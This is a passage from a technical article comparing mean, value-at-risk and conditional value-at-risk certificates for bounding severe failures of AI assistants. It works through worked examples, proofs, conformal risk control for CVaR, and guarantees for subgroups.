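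These results come from a model in which prices move continuously. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps and finds that they push the investor towards protecting every state, which eases the problem. It also finds that an investor who overlooks or underestimates the jumps fails to meet the VaR limit.

None of these figures applies to an AI developer, who doesn't buy protection at market prices, but the incentive still applies if the worst failures are the most expensive to prevent. A team with a fixed budget for safety work and a target for VaR at 0.99 would then do best to spend all of it on other failures. Simeone finds the same structure in prediction sets. He proves that the action with the best VaR is also the best worst-case action for a suitably chosen set, and the set in his proof leaves out exactly the outcomes in which that action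 does worst.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Quantile guarantees can also fail when a developer combines systems. Suppose an AI product has two components that fail independently, each with a 0.8% chance of a loss of 1 and no loss otherwise. Each component has no loss in 99.2% of cases, so its VaR at 0.99 is 0. The product's loss is the sum of the two:

| Summed loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.992^2 = 0.984064$ |
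| 1 | $2 \times 0.008 \times 0.992 = 0.015872$ |
| 2 | $0.008^2 = 0.000064$ |

The product avoids loss in only 98.4% of cases, so its VaR at 0.99 is 1, the loss from a severe failure. Its certified value therefore can't be lower than 1, even though both components have the best possible certificate.

A measure $\rho$ is subadditive if this can never happen, that is, if

$$\rho(X+Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$$

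for all losses $X$ and $Y$. Artzner and co-authors (1999) made subadditivity one of four requirements for what they called a coherent measure of risk, and criticised VaR for violating it, as Basak and Shapiro recount. The expected loss always satisfies it, with equality.

CVaR satisfies it too. Take the worst 1% of cases for the sum $X+Y$. The average of $X$ over those cases cannot exceed the average of $X$ over its own worst 1%, and the same holds for $Y$. Adding the two averages gives the inequality. In the example, each component has a CVaR at 0.99 of $0.008/0.01 = 0.8$. For the sum, the tail consists of the 0.0064% of cases with a loss of 2 and enough cases with a loss of 1 to fill the rest:

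$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.99} = \frac{0.000064 \times 2 + 0.009936 \times 1}{0.01} = 1.0064.$$

This is well below $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$.

Acerbi and Tasche warn that some definitions of expected shortfall lose coherence when the loss distribution has jumps. The portfolio definition, applied literally, gives each component 0.008, because the component's VaR is 0 and the average then covers all cases. It gives the sum about 1.004, more than sixty times the two components' combined total. Acerbi and Tasche's definition splits ties and stays coherent for every distribution.

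*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper that defends VaR, found through theory and simulation that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications. For example, when losses are jointly normal and the level is above one half, VaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. The paper concludes that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure.

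Scores for AI outputs are seldom close to normally distributed, and VaR can break down for rare all-or-nothing failures, though only at certain failure rates. With two independent components that fail equally often, it breaks down at level 0.99 only if each fails in more than about 0.5% of cases and at most 1%. With ten components the lower limit drops to about 0.1%, so the range of failure rates that cause the problem widens with the number of parts, as it does with the number of steps in a long task.

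A developer who has only quantile certificates can still combine them, but the combined certificate holds at a lower level. If each component's loss exceeds its bound, $v_1$ or $v_2$, with probability at most 1%, then the probability that at least one exceeds its bound is at most 2%. The summed loss is therefore at most $v_1 + v_2$ in at least 98% of cases, whether or not the components fail independently. To get a certificate at 0.99 for the whole product, the developer needs one at 0.995 for each component. Each component in the example has a VaR of 1 at that level, so the developer can see the problem before combining them.

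### Why bank regulators changed measure

Banks must hold capital against losses on the assets they trade. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced VaR with expected shortfall for banks that calculate this capital with their own risk models. According to the Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), VaR left out losses with less than a 1% probability, which created "perverse incentives" to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but could lose a great deal in rare ones. A reform published in 2009, after the financial crisis, had added a VaR calculated for stressed markets, but the incentive remained.

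The new measure is expected shortfall at 97.5%. The Basel Committee describes it as roughly equivalent to the old VaR at 99%, with a larger difference when extreme losses are more common. For normally distributed losses, the two are almost the same, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. In the running example, however, CVaR at 0.975 averages the worst 250 requests and comes to 0.27, more than five times the VaR of 0.05.

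When banks have too few observed prices to model a risk, the committee's rules exclude that risk from the expected shortfall calculation and require a stress test instead. Rare severe AI failures pose a similar problem, because a developer may have no recorded examples of the failures that matter most.

### The case for quantiles

A quantile does not depend on how severe the losses beyond it are, which is a limitation but also its main advantage. Suppose the developer decides that severe failures are much worse than first assumed, and raises the loss of each of the 20 severe failures from 1 to 1,000. The mean rises from 0.0105 to about 2.01 and CVaR at 0.99 rises from 0.60 to 200.4, while VaR stays at 0.05. A team may never agree whether a death is a hundred or a million times as bad as a wrong appointment time, but to certify a quantile they need to agree only on which outputs are worse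 than the threshold.

Quantiles also need no cap on the loss. The CRC test and Hoeffding's inequality both use the largest possible loss, because an event too rare to appear in the calibration set could otherwise be bad enough to dominate the mean. For a quantile it is enough to count. Suppose a developer draws $n$ independent calibration losses and certifies the largest of them as a bound on $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$. The bound is wrong only if all $n$ losses fall below the true quantile. Each does so with probability at most $\beta$, so

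$$P(\text{the bound is wrong}) \le \beta^n.$$

At $\beta = 0.99$, this is below 5% once $n$ reaches 299. A developer with 299 examples can therefore certify VaR at 0.99 with 95% confidence for any loss distribution.

With more data, the developer can use a lower-ranked loss as the bound, but it may still be far above the true VaR when scores take few values. With 10,000 examples, the same counting argument gives roughly the 9,917th smallest loss as the bound at 95% confidence. If the calibration losses matched the table exactly, that loss would be 0.5, ten times the true VaR. The bound would be only 17 places too high in the ranking, but the loss jumps from 0.05 to 0.5 within those places.

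Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, studied how much an estimated risk changes when the data set changes. They found a conflict between subadditivity and robustness, and concluded that CVaR leads to a less robust procedure than historical VaR, which takes the quantile directly from past losses. This is because, on an uncapped scale, a single wrongly recorded loss of a million can dominate the average of the worst 1%.

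Capping the loss weakens this objection considerably. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one of 10,000 scores can move CVaR at 0.99 by at most 0.01, but the quantile may move much further. If a labeller wrongly gives one harmless request in the running example a loss of 1, then 101 requests exceed 0.05 and VaR jumps from 0.05 to 0.5, while CVaR rises only from 0.600 to 0.605.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk (2014)* proposes a compromise called median shortfall, which is the median of the tail losses instead of their mean. It cites Kou, Peng and Heyde, who argue that measures used in legal enforcement, such as capital requirements, must be robust. The median of the worst 1% is the quantile at 0.995. This is 1 for system P and 0.1 for system Q, so median shortfall correctly ranks P as riskier. However, if P's severe failures made up 0.4% of cases instead of 0.9%, median shortfall would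 miss them, as VaR at 0.99 already does.

A risk measure that is robust to errors in the data may not be robust when somebody optimises it. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, found that in many simple problems, optimising a quantile (VaR) generally gives solutions that are not robust, while optimising CVaR (expected shortfall) gives robust ones. A quantile is therefore easier to trust when developers did not choose the system to optimise it. A developer who wants to publish a quantile can first choose the system by its mean or CVaR, then compute the quantile on fresh data.

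## How far does a bound on the average of the worst cases limit severe failures?

If CVaR at 0.99 is at most 0.60, no more than 60 of the 10,000 requests can be severe failures. In the running example, the certified mean permits 105 and the certified quantile permits 100. The bound of 60 can be proved in a few lines, but a developer who wants to certify CVaR from data also needs a second formula for CVaR.

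### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR requires finding the tail first and then averaging over it. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that one minimisation does both:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \min_{t}\Big\{\,t + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,E\big[(L-t)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $t$ is a trial threshold for where the tail begins. The excess $(L-t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss is above $t$, or 0 if it isn't. The expectation averages the excess over all cases, and dividing by $1-\beta$ spreads the same total over the tail alone. Adding $t$ turns the excess back into a loss.

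To prove the formula, start from CVaR as the average of the quantile function $F^{-1}(p)$ over positions $p$ from $\beta$ to 1. Every loss is at most $t + (L-t)_+$, so for any $t$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le t + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 \big(F^{-1}(p)-t\big)_+dp \le t + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,E\big[(L-t)_+\big].$$

The second step adds any excess from outside the tail. At $t = \mathrm{VaR}_\beta$ both steps become equalities, because every loss in the tail is at least $t$ and no loss outside it exceeds $t$.

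In the running example at $\beta = 0.99$, dividing by $1-\beta$ means multiplying by 100:

| Threshold $t$ | Average excess | $t + 100 \times$ average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.0055 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.0035 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.0005 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The minimum is 0.60, as before. Every $t$ from 0.05 to 0.5 gives this minimum, because exactly 100 requests have losses above $t$ until $t$ reaches 0.5, so raising $t$ by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the first term and subtracts 0.01 from the second. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the minimising thresholds form an interval whose left end is VaR, which is 0.05 here.

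A developer can also use the formula to find the system settings with the lowest CVaR by minimising over the settings and $t$ together, without a separate search for the quantile.

### Ties at the quantile

Rockafellar and Uryasev's later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete losses, and the proof above works for those too. At $\beta = 0.995$, where only some of the requests tied at 0.5 fit in the tail, the formula gives $0.5 + 200 \times 0.001 = 0.70$, the same value that the tie-splitting definition gives.

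Averaging every loss at or above VaR gives the wrong CVaR here (0.60), and so does averaging only the losses strictly above VaR (1). Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) warn in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that CVaR in general equals neither average.

*SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harms from language models, takes the first shortcut. Its main safety measure is CVaR at 0.95, which it defines as the mean of all losses at or above VaR. In the running example, that definition gives 0.105 at level 0.95, while the true CVaR is 0.16. The difference is negligible when few cases have a loss exactly equal to VaR.

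### How the measures limit one another

For losses that are never negative,

$$E[L] \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le \frac{E[L]}{1-\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{VaR}_\beta \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta.$$

CVaR is never below the mean or VaR because the quantile function never decreases. Setting $t = 0$ in the formula gives the upper limit on CVaR.

CVaR equals the mean when every case has the same loss. It reaches $E[L]/(1-\beta)$ when all the nonzero losses fit inside the tail. System P in the previous section is an example, with a mean loss of 0.009 and a CVaR of 0.9 at $\beta = 0.99$.

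A CVaR certificate of $c$ is therefore also a certificate of $c$ for the mean and for VaR at the same level. Conversely, a mean certificate of $\alpha$ gives a CVaR certificate of $\alpha/(1-\beta)$, but this bound can be useless when losses are capped. In the running example, the bound is 1.05, while losses are already capped at 1.

### The limit on severe failures

Suppose a certificate guarantees that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le c$. Then for every severity level $x$ above $c$,

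$$P(L \ge x) \le \frac{(1-\beta)\,c}{x}.$$

To prove this, let $p = P(L \ge x)$. If $p$ were at least $1-\beta$, the whole tail would consist of losses of $x$ or more, and CVaR would be at least $x$, which is above $c$. So $p$ is smaller than the tail mass, and all the cases with a loss of at least $x$ fit inside the tail. They contribute at least $px$ to its total loss, and the other cases contribute at least 0. Hence

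$$c \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \ge \frac{p\,x}{1-\beta},$$

and rearranging gives the bound.

No better bound is possible from $c$ alone. A system whose loss is $x$ with probability $(1-\beta)c/x$ and 0 otherwise meets the bound exactly. It satisfies the certificate because all its nonzero losses fall within the tail, where the average loss, including zeros, is $c$. With $\beta = 0.99$, $c = 0.60$ and $x = 1$, this system averages 60 severe failures per 10,000 requests and makes no other errors.

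For a loss threshold at or below $c$, the certificate doesn't limit how often losses reach the threshold, because every request could have a loss of exactly $c$. The next table compares the three certificates from the running example.

| Severity level $x$ | Permitted by mean ≤ 0.0105 | Permitted by VaR ≤ 0.05 | Permitted by CVaR ≤ 0.60 | Actual requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
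| 0.5 | 210 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 105 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

CVaR gives the tightest upper bound on severe failures but the loosest on moderate errors, so a user who would be badly hurt by losses of 0.5 learns more from the quantile guarantee.

The mean certificate permits up to 105 severe failures, each with a loss of 1, because the losses of all 10,000 requests sum to 105. The worst 100 requests account for 60 of that total, and the 900 mild errors account for the other 45, but CVaR includes only the 60. So when the certified values are exact and $c$ is below 1, the CVaR ceiling on losses of 1 never exceeds the mean ceiling.

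### An equivalent bound on the mean

Markov's inequality with a mean of $(1-\beta)c$ gives the same ceiling, $(1-\beta)c/x$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, presents Markov's inequality as the solution to the problem of finding the highest probability of exceeding a threshold among all nonnegative distributions with a given mean. For thresholds above $c$, fixing a CVaR of $c$ instead of a mean of $(1-\beta)c$ gives the same worst distribution, with some losses at the threshold and the rest at 0.

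Take $\beta = 0.99$ and $c = 0.2$. The equivalent mean is 0.002, and both certificates allow a loss of 1 in 0.2% of cases. They differ only in what they allow at lower severities:

| Severity level $x$ | Permitted by mean ≤ 0.002 | Permitted by CVaR ≤ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

Certifying a mean loss of at most 0.002 is strictly stronger than certifying a CVaR of at most 0.2. The mean bound implies the CVaR bound, but a system with a loss of 0.2 on every request meets the CVaR bound while its mean is 100 times the mean bound. So a CVaR certificate doesn't limit severe failures more tightly than a sufficiently low mean certificate. Its advantage is that a system with many mild errors can still obtain one.

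Suppose a developer removes every loss of 0.5 or 1 from the running example and keeps the 900 mild errors. The mean is then 0.0045, so the assistant fails the mean test even though it has no severe failures. Its CVaR at 0.99 is 0.05, well below the limit of 0.2.

Mild errors do use up some of the CVaR allowance. With those 900 errors, the assistant could have at most 15 severe failures instead of 20, because losses of 0.05 would fill the other 85 places in the tail. Fifteen severe failures would give a CVaR of 0.1925, and sixteen would give 0.202.

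### What disappears inside the tail

CVaR weights every position in the tail equally, so a developer can trade moderate errors for severe ones within the worst 1%, just as the mean allows across all requests. Suppose that, of the 80 losses equal to 0.5, an update raises 36 to 1 and lowers 40 to 0.05. Severe failures rise from 20 to 56, but none of the three certificates changes, because the summed loss stays at 105, VaR at 0.99 stays at 0.05 and CVaR at 0.99 stays at 0.60.

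A higher level does register it:

| Worst 100 requests | Severe failures | CVaR at 0.99 | CVaR at 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 losses of 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 1, 80 of 0.5 (before the update) | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 56 of 1, 4 of 0.5, 40 of 0.05 (after it) | 56 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Another remedy is to use a spectral risk measure, which gives more weight to worse cases. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* notes that every such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. An equal mixture of the two CVaRs in the table rises from 0.65 before the update to 0.80 after it. A certificate of 0.65 for that mixture permits up to 43 severe failures, because each severe failure in the worst 0.5% adds 0.015 to the mixture.

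Raising $\beta$ while keeping $c$ fixed always lowers the ceiling, since $(1-\beta)c$ shrinks. But the same system has a higher CVaR at a higher level, so the developer may have to accept a larger $c$. For the original assistant, the two effects combine as follows:

| Level $\beta$ | Requests in the tail | CVaR | Severe failures permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.0105 | 105 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.105 | 105 |
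| 0.95 | 500 | 0.16 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 0.995 | 50 | 0.70 | 35 |
| 0.9979 | 21 | 0.976 | 20 |
| 0.998 | 20 | 1 | no limit |

As the CVaR level rises, the ceiling on severe failures falls to their true number, and then CVaR no longer provides a ceiling. At 0.998 the tail consists entirely of losses of 1, so CVaR equals 1, as it would for any system with a loss of 1 in at least 0.2% of cases. The most informative level has a tail slightly larger than the group of severe failures, but a developer rarely knows in advance how many there will be. Reporting CVaR at several levels avoids having to guess.

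CVaR can equal the worst case when there are few distinct cases. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) applies CVaR to groups of bird photographs, scoring each group by how little information its images carry about the bird after accounting for the background. Because VaR never exceeds CVaR, a bound on CVaR at level $\beta$ guarantees a minimum amount of information in at least a $\beta$ share of the groups. But with four equally weighted groups and a level of 0.95, the tail holds only a fifth of one group, so CVaR is the worst group's score. Mansouri acknowledges that this audit can't show any benefit from averaging over a tail.

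A user may prefer to fix a severity and ask for a frequency. The buffered probability of exceedance, which *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) describes as the inverse of CVaR, is the share of requests, counted from the worst down, whose average severity equals a chosen $x$. For $x = 0.75$ in the running example it is 0.4%, because the worst 40 requests average exactly 0.75. Only 0.2% of requests reach 0.75. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) states that this measure is more conservative than the ordinary failure probability. Unlike a count of the failures beyond $x$, it also rises when those failures get worse.

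### Extending conformal risk control to CVaR

The CRC proof relies on the next case's expected loss being a plain average over all $n+1$ cases. CVaR is not a plain average, because whether a case belongs to the tail depends on the other losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether CRC could control CVaR. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem by fixing $t$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. This removes the minimum and leaves an ordinary expectation, which CRC can bound.

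Their procedure, with $\lambda$ again standing for the system's level of caution, has three steps.

1. Choose $t$ without using the calibration data.
2. Transform every calibration loss:

$$\tilde L_i(\lambda) = t + \frac{(L_i(\lambda)-t)_+}{1-\beta}.$$

If the original loss has a cap $B \ge t$, the transformed loss has the cap $\tilde B = t + (B-t)/(1-\beta)$.

3. Deploy the least cautious setting that passes the CRC test on the transformed losses:

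$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde L_i(\lambda) + \tilde B\Big) \le c.$$

If no setting passes, the developer deploys the most cautious one, and the theorem then assumes that its CVaR is at most $c$. (Yeh and colleagues write $\delta$ for the level and $\alpha$ for the target, and their $\lambda$ increases with aggressiveness instead of caution.)

The proof combines two facts. A higher original loss never gives a lower transformed loss, so if more caution can't raise the first, it can't raise the second. The transformed losses are also still exchangeable, because the same fixed $t$ applies to all of them. CRC therefore guarantees that the next transformed loss has an expectation of at most $c$. Since CVaR is the minimum over all thresholds, it can't exceed the value at this particular $t$:

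$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\big(L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big) \le t + \frac{E\big[(L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)-t)_+\big]}{1-\beta} = E\big[\tilde L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le c.$$

As in CRC, the guarantee averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as the next case.

Any $t$ chosen in this way gives a valid guarantee, but a poor choice makes the system more cautious than necessary. Suppose the target is 0.65 and one setting produces the losses in the running example. With plenty of data, that setting passes at $t = 0.25$, where the transformed losses average 0.60, but fails at $t = 0$ and $t = 0.75$, where they average 1.05 and 0.80. Yeh and colleagues recommend trying several values on separate data, such as the training set, and keeping the one that makes the system least cautious. Tuning $t$ on the calibration losses themselves would treat the calibration cases differently from the next case,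 and the proof would no longer apply.

The transformation also relaxes ordinary CRC's requirement that no loss rise as $\lambda$ grows. An assistant that refuses more requests as $\lambda$ grows violates this requirement, because caution lowers some losses and raises others. Yeh and colleagues prove that their CVaR guarantee still holds if each request's loss moves in only one direction and no loss exceeds $t$ at the most cautious setting, with $t \le c$. A loss that rises with caution then never exceeds $t$, so its transformed value is constant. If refusing a harmless question has a loss of 0.05, the developer can set $t = 0.05$ and apply the theorem with a target of 0.2. The theorem doesn't apply at that target if refusing an urgent medical question has a loss of 0.5.

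Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, use no fixed threshold and don't assume exchangeability. Their procedure updates $t$ and the system's caution after every case, and they prove that the CVaR of the losses observed over $T$ cases exceeds the target by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$. Comparable methods for the mean achieve a margin proportional to $1/T$. The constant is large when the tail covers a small share of cases. For losses between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.99$, the constant in their proof exceeds 2,500, so the proved margin drops below 0.1 only after more than 600 million cases. The margin on real data may be far smaller than this worst-case bound.

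### How much calibration data a CVaR bound needs

In the procedure of Yeh and colleagues, the transformed cap determines the minimum amount of data. Take $\beta = 0.99$, $c = 0.2$ and $B = 1$, and suppose every calibration loss is 0. For $t$ between 0 and 0.2, each transformed loss equals $t$ and the cap is $t + 100(1-t)$. The test becomes

$$t + \frac{100\,(1-t)}{n+1} \le 0.2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n+1 \ge \frac{100\,(1-t)}{0.2-t}.$$

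The right-hand side grows with $t$, from 500 at $t = 0$ to 900 at $t = 0.1$. A negative $t$ does not help because it makes the transformed value of a zero loss positive and raises the cap. A threshold of 0.2 or more can never pass. The developer therefore needs at least 499 calibration cases, even if every loss is zero.

Ordinary CRC also needs at least 499 cases for a mean bound of 0.002, since $1/0.002 - 1 = 499$. At $t = 0$ the two tests are identical, because every transformed loss is $100L$ and dividing both sides of the CVaR test by 100 gives the mean test. In general, the minimum number of cases for a cap of 1 is $1/((1-\beta)c) - 1$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.999 with the same $c$ cuts the permitted rate of severe failures to 0.02% and raises the minimum to 4,999 cases.

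A positive $t$ requires more data but lets the system make mild errors. The assistant in the earlier example has a loss of 0.05 on 9% of requests and makes no worse errors. At $t = 0$ its transformed losses average 0.45, so it fails the test however large the calibration set is. At $t = 0.05$ every transformed loss is 0.05, and 633 cases are enough. Each severe failure in the calibration set then adds as much to the test as the cap correction does, so one such failure doubles the number of cases required to 1,266.

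A developer who cares only about losses of 1 doesn't need CVaR. With a loss that counts only severe failures, ordinary CRC at a target of 0.002 needs 499 cases with no severe failure among them. For the assistant with mild errors, the CVaR certificate needs 134 more cases, but it covers every severity above 0.2 at once. For example, at most 0.4% of cases can have a loss of 0.5 or more, and at most 0.25% can have a loss of 0.8 or more.

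## Why does a CVaR bound protect every large enough group?

The 20 severe failures in the running example might come from all kinds of users, or they might all be answers to questions in Swahili. The loss distribution is the same either way, and so are all three certificates. But a CVaR bound still limits the average loss of any large enough group. The worst 100 of the 10,000 requests have an average loss of 0.60, and no other 100 requests can have a higher average. So if at least 1% of requests are in Swahili, their average loss is at most 0.60, even if nobody measured it separately.

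### CVaR as the worst permitted reweighting

The general result concerns reweighting. Give each case a multiplier $W \ge 0$, so that a case with a multiplier of 3 counts as if it were three times as common. The multipliers must average 1, so that the new shares still add up to 100%. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L) = \max\Big\{E[WL] \;:\; 0 \le W \le \tfrac{1}{1-\beta},\; E[W] = 1\Big\}.$$

This is the dual form of CVaR. It says that CVaR is the largest mean loss you can get by reweighting the cases without giving any case more than $1/(1-\beta)$ times its original weight. At $\beta = 0.99$, the limit is 100 times.

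We first show that no permitted reweighting gives more than CVaR. For any permitted $W$ and any threshold $t$,

$$E[WL] = t + E[W(L-t)] \le t + E[W(L-t)_+] \le t + \frac{1}{1-\beta}E[(L-t)_+].$$

The equality holds because the multipliers average 1, and the last step uses the cap. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the smallest value of the right-hand side over all $t$ is CVaR.

It remains to find a reweighting that reaches CVaR. If one case is below the cap while a case with a lower loss has a positive multiplier, moving weight from the lower loss to the higher one raises the mean. The worst reweighting therefore loads the highest losses up to the cap and works downwards until the weight runs out. With $q = \mathrm{VaR}_\beta$, it is

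$$W^* = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1-\beta} & \text{if } L > q,\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\beta-P(L>q)}{(1-\beta)\,P(L=q)} & \text{if } L = q,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } L < q.\end{cases}$$

The middle line handles ties by splitting the remaining weight equally among the cases at $q$. (If $P(L=q)=0$, no weight remains and the line isn't needed.) Each case's weight stays within the cap because the cases at or above $q$ make up at least a share $1-\beta$ of all cases. Multiplying out $E[W^*L]$ gives the tie-splitting formula for CVaR, which completes the proof.

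At $\beta = 0.995$ in the running example, the cap is 200. The 20 severe failures each get a multiplier of 200, which gives them 40% of the total weight. The 80 losses of 0.5 each get a multiplier of 75 and make up the other 60%. The weighted mean is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70$, as before.

If a loss is always 0 or 1 and failures have probability $p$, a reweighting can raise their share to $p/(1-\beta)$ but not above 1. CVaR is therefore $\min\{p/(1-\beta),\,1\}$. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026) also derives this formula from the dual form.

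### Any group at least as large as the tail

Let $G$ be a group that contains a share $m \ge 1-\beta$ of all cases. Give every case in the group the multiplier $1/m$ and every other case 0. The multipliers average 1 and stay within the cap, so this reweighting is permitted, and its mean is the group's mean loss:

$$E[L \mid G] = E[WL] \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le c.$$

The proof doesn't depend on what the members of $G$ have in common, so a CVaR bound covers every large enough group, including groups defined by combinations of attributes that the developer never recorded. This is a practical advantage over testing groups one by one. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) points out that such testing may be infeasible when the groups are combinations of attributes such as sex, age and race, because there are so many combinations.

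*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. An update can fix failed tasks while making the agent worse at tasks it used to do well. Suppose performance on those previously successful tasks, scored from 0 to 1, changes by at most 0.01 on average. A group containing 1% of the tasks could still go from complete success to complete failure. If instead the CVaR of the change at level 0.99 is at most 0.01, no group containing at least 1% of the tasks can change by more than 0.01 on average.

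Cai and colleagues show that, in the worst case, estimating CVaR at level $\beta$ to a given accuracy takes about $1/(1-\beta)$ times as much data as estimating the mean, or about 100 times as much at level 0.99.

The group bound also holds when losses are tied, but it may be that no group reaches it. Suppose a benchmark has four equally common prompts, one of which always fails while the others never do. At $\beta = 0.6$ the tail consists of the failing prompt's 25% of cases and another 15% with no loss, so CVaR is $0.25/0.4 = 0.625$. If groups must be made up of whole prompts, a group needs at least two prompts to cover 40% of cases, so its mean loss is at most 0.5. Cai and colleagues credit Acerbi and Tasche with showing that such gaps can occur. The gap closes if a group can include some of a prompt's cases without the rest, such as those that arrive on certain days.

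### What smaller groups get

If a group is smaller than the tail, the multiplier $1/m$ exceeds the cap. The most that a reweighting can do is give every member the multiplier $1/(1-\beta)$ and spread the remaining weight over other cases, whose losses are at least 0. This gives

$$c \ge \frac{E[L\,\mathbf{1}_G]}{1-\beta} = \frac{m}{1-\beta}\,E[L \mid G], \qquad\text{so}\qquad E[L \mid G] \le \frac{c\,(1-\beta)}{m}.$$

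With $\beta = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, a group that makes up 5% of traffic can have a mean loss of up to 0.4. For a group that makes up 2%, the system can fail on every request. If it never fails for anybody else, its CVaR is exactly $0.02/0.1 = 0.2$, so it meets the certificate. On a service with a million daily requests, this group would receive 20,000 severe failures a day.

A certified mean also gives a bound for every group. In the worst case the group accounts for all of the loss, so

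$$E[L \mid G] \le \frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

A certified quantile allows a $1-\beta$ share of cases to exceed $v$, and all of them could belong to the same group. If no loss exceeds $B$,

$$E[L \mid G] \le v + (B-v)\min\Big\{1,\frac{1-\beta}{m}\Big\}.$$

The next table gives the highest mean loss that each certificate from the running example permits. The last column gives the actual mean loss of the worst group of each size in the example.

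| Group's share of requests | Mean ≤ 0.0105 | VaR ≤ 0.05 at 0.99 | CVaR ≤ 0.60 at 0.99 | Actual worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.021 | 0.069 | 0.60 | 0.021 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.145 | 0.60 | 0.105 |
| 2% | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.6% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |

Here the CVaR certificate gives the best bound only for groups that make up between 0.6% and about 1.7% of requests. For larger groups, the certified mean gives a better one. The last column is CVaR at level $1-m$, so a developer who worries about groups of 2% could lower the bound for those groups from 0.525 to 0.325 by certifying CVaR at 0.98 instead.

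The standard deviation of the loss, $\sigma$, also limits what can happen to a group. Cai and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show how far a group's improvement can fall below the average improvement. For losses, the same argument gives

$$E[L \mid G] \le E[L] + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}.$$

In the running example $\sigma$ is about 0.064, so a group of 1% has a mean loss of at most 0.65. This bound is nearly as tight as the CVaR bound and much tighter than the bound of 1 from the mean alone.

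### Unlucky requests and hard prompts

Suppose one assistant has a 1% chance of a severe failure on every prompt, while another always fails severely on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a mean loss of 0.01 and a CVaR at 0.99 of 1, but the second assistant's failures all fall on the users who send those prompts.

The first assistant's worst 1% of requests have nothing in common except that they failed. Every group defined by its prompts, such as medical questions or questions in Swahili, has a mean loss of 0.01, and a user who asks again will usually get a good answer. The second assistant's failing prompts form a group with a mean loss of 1, and asking again never helps. The hard polyp images that ordinary CRC handled badly were also a group defined by its inputs.

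Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, distinguish the two situations by first averaging the loss over everything that can happen with each input $X$, which gives $\mu(X) = E[L \mid X]$. They then take the CVaR of $\mu(X)$ instead of the CVaR of $L$. At level 0.99, this input-based CVaR is 0.01 for the first assistant and 1 for the second.

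The dual form shows that the input-based CVaR never exceeds the ordinary CVaR, because a reweighting that depends only on the input is also a reweighting of cases, and $E[W(X)L] = E[W(X)\mu(X)]$. The two are equal when the input completely determines the loss.

The input-based CVaR is lower, but a bound on it gives less protection. If the ordinary CVaR at 0.99 is at most 0.01, at most one request in 10,000 can be a severe failure. An input-based CVaR of 0.01 guarantees only that the mean loss is at most 0.01, which allows 100 severe failures in 10,000 requests, the rate at which the first assistant fails.

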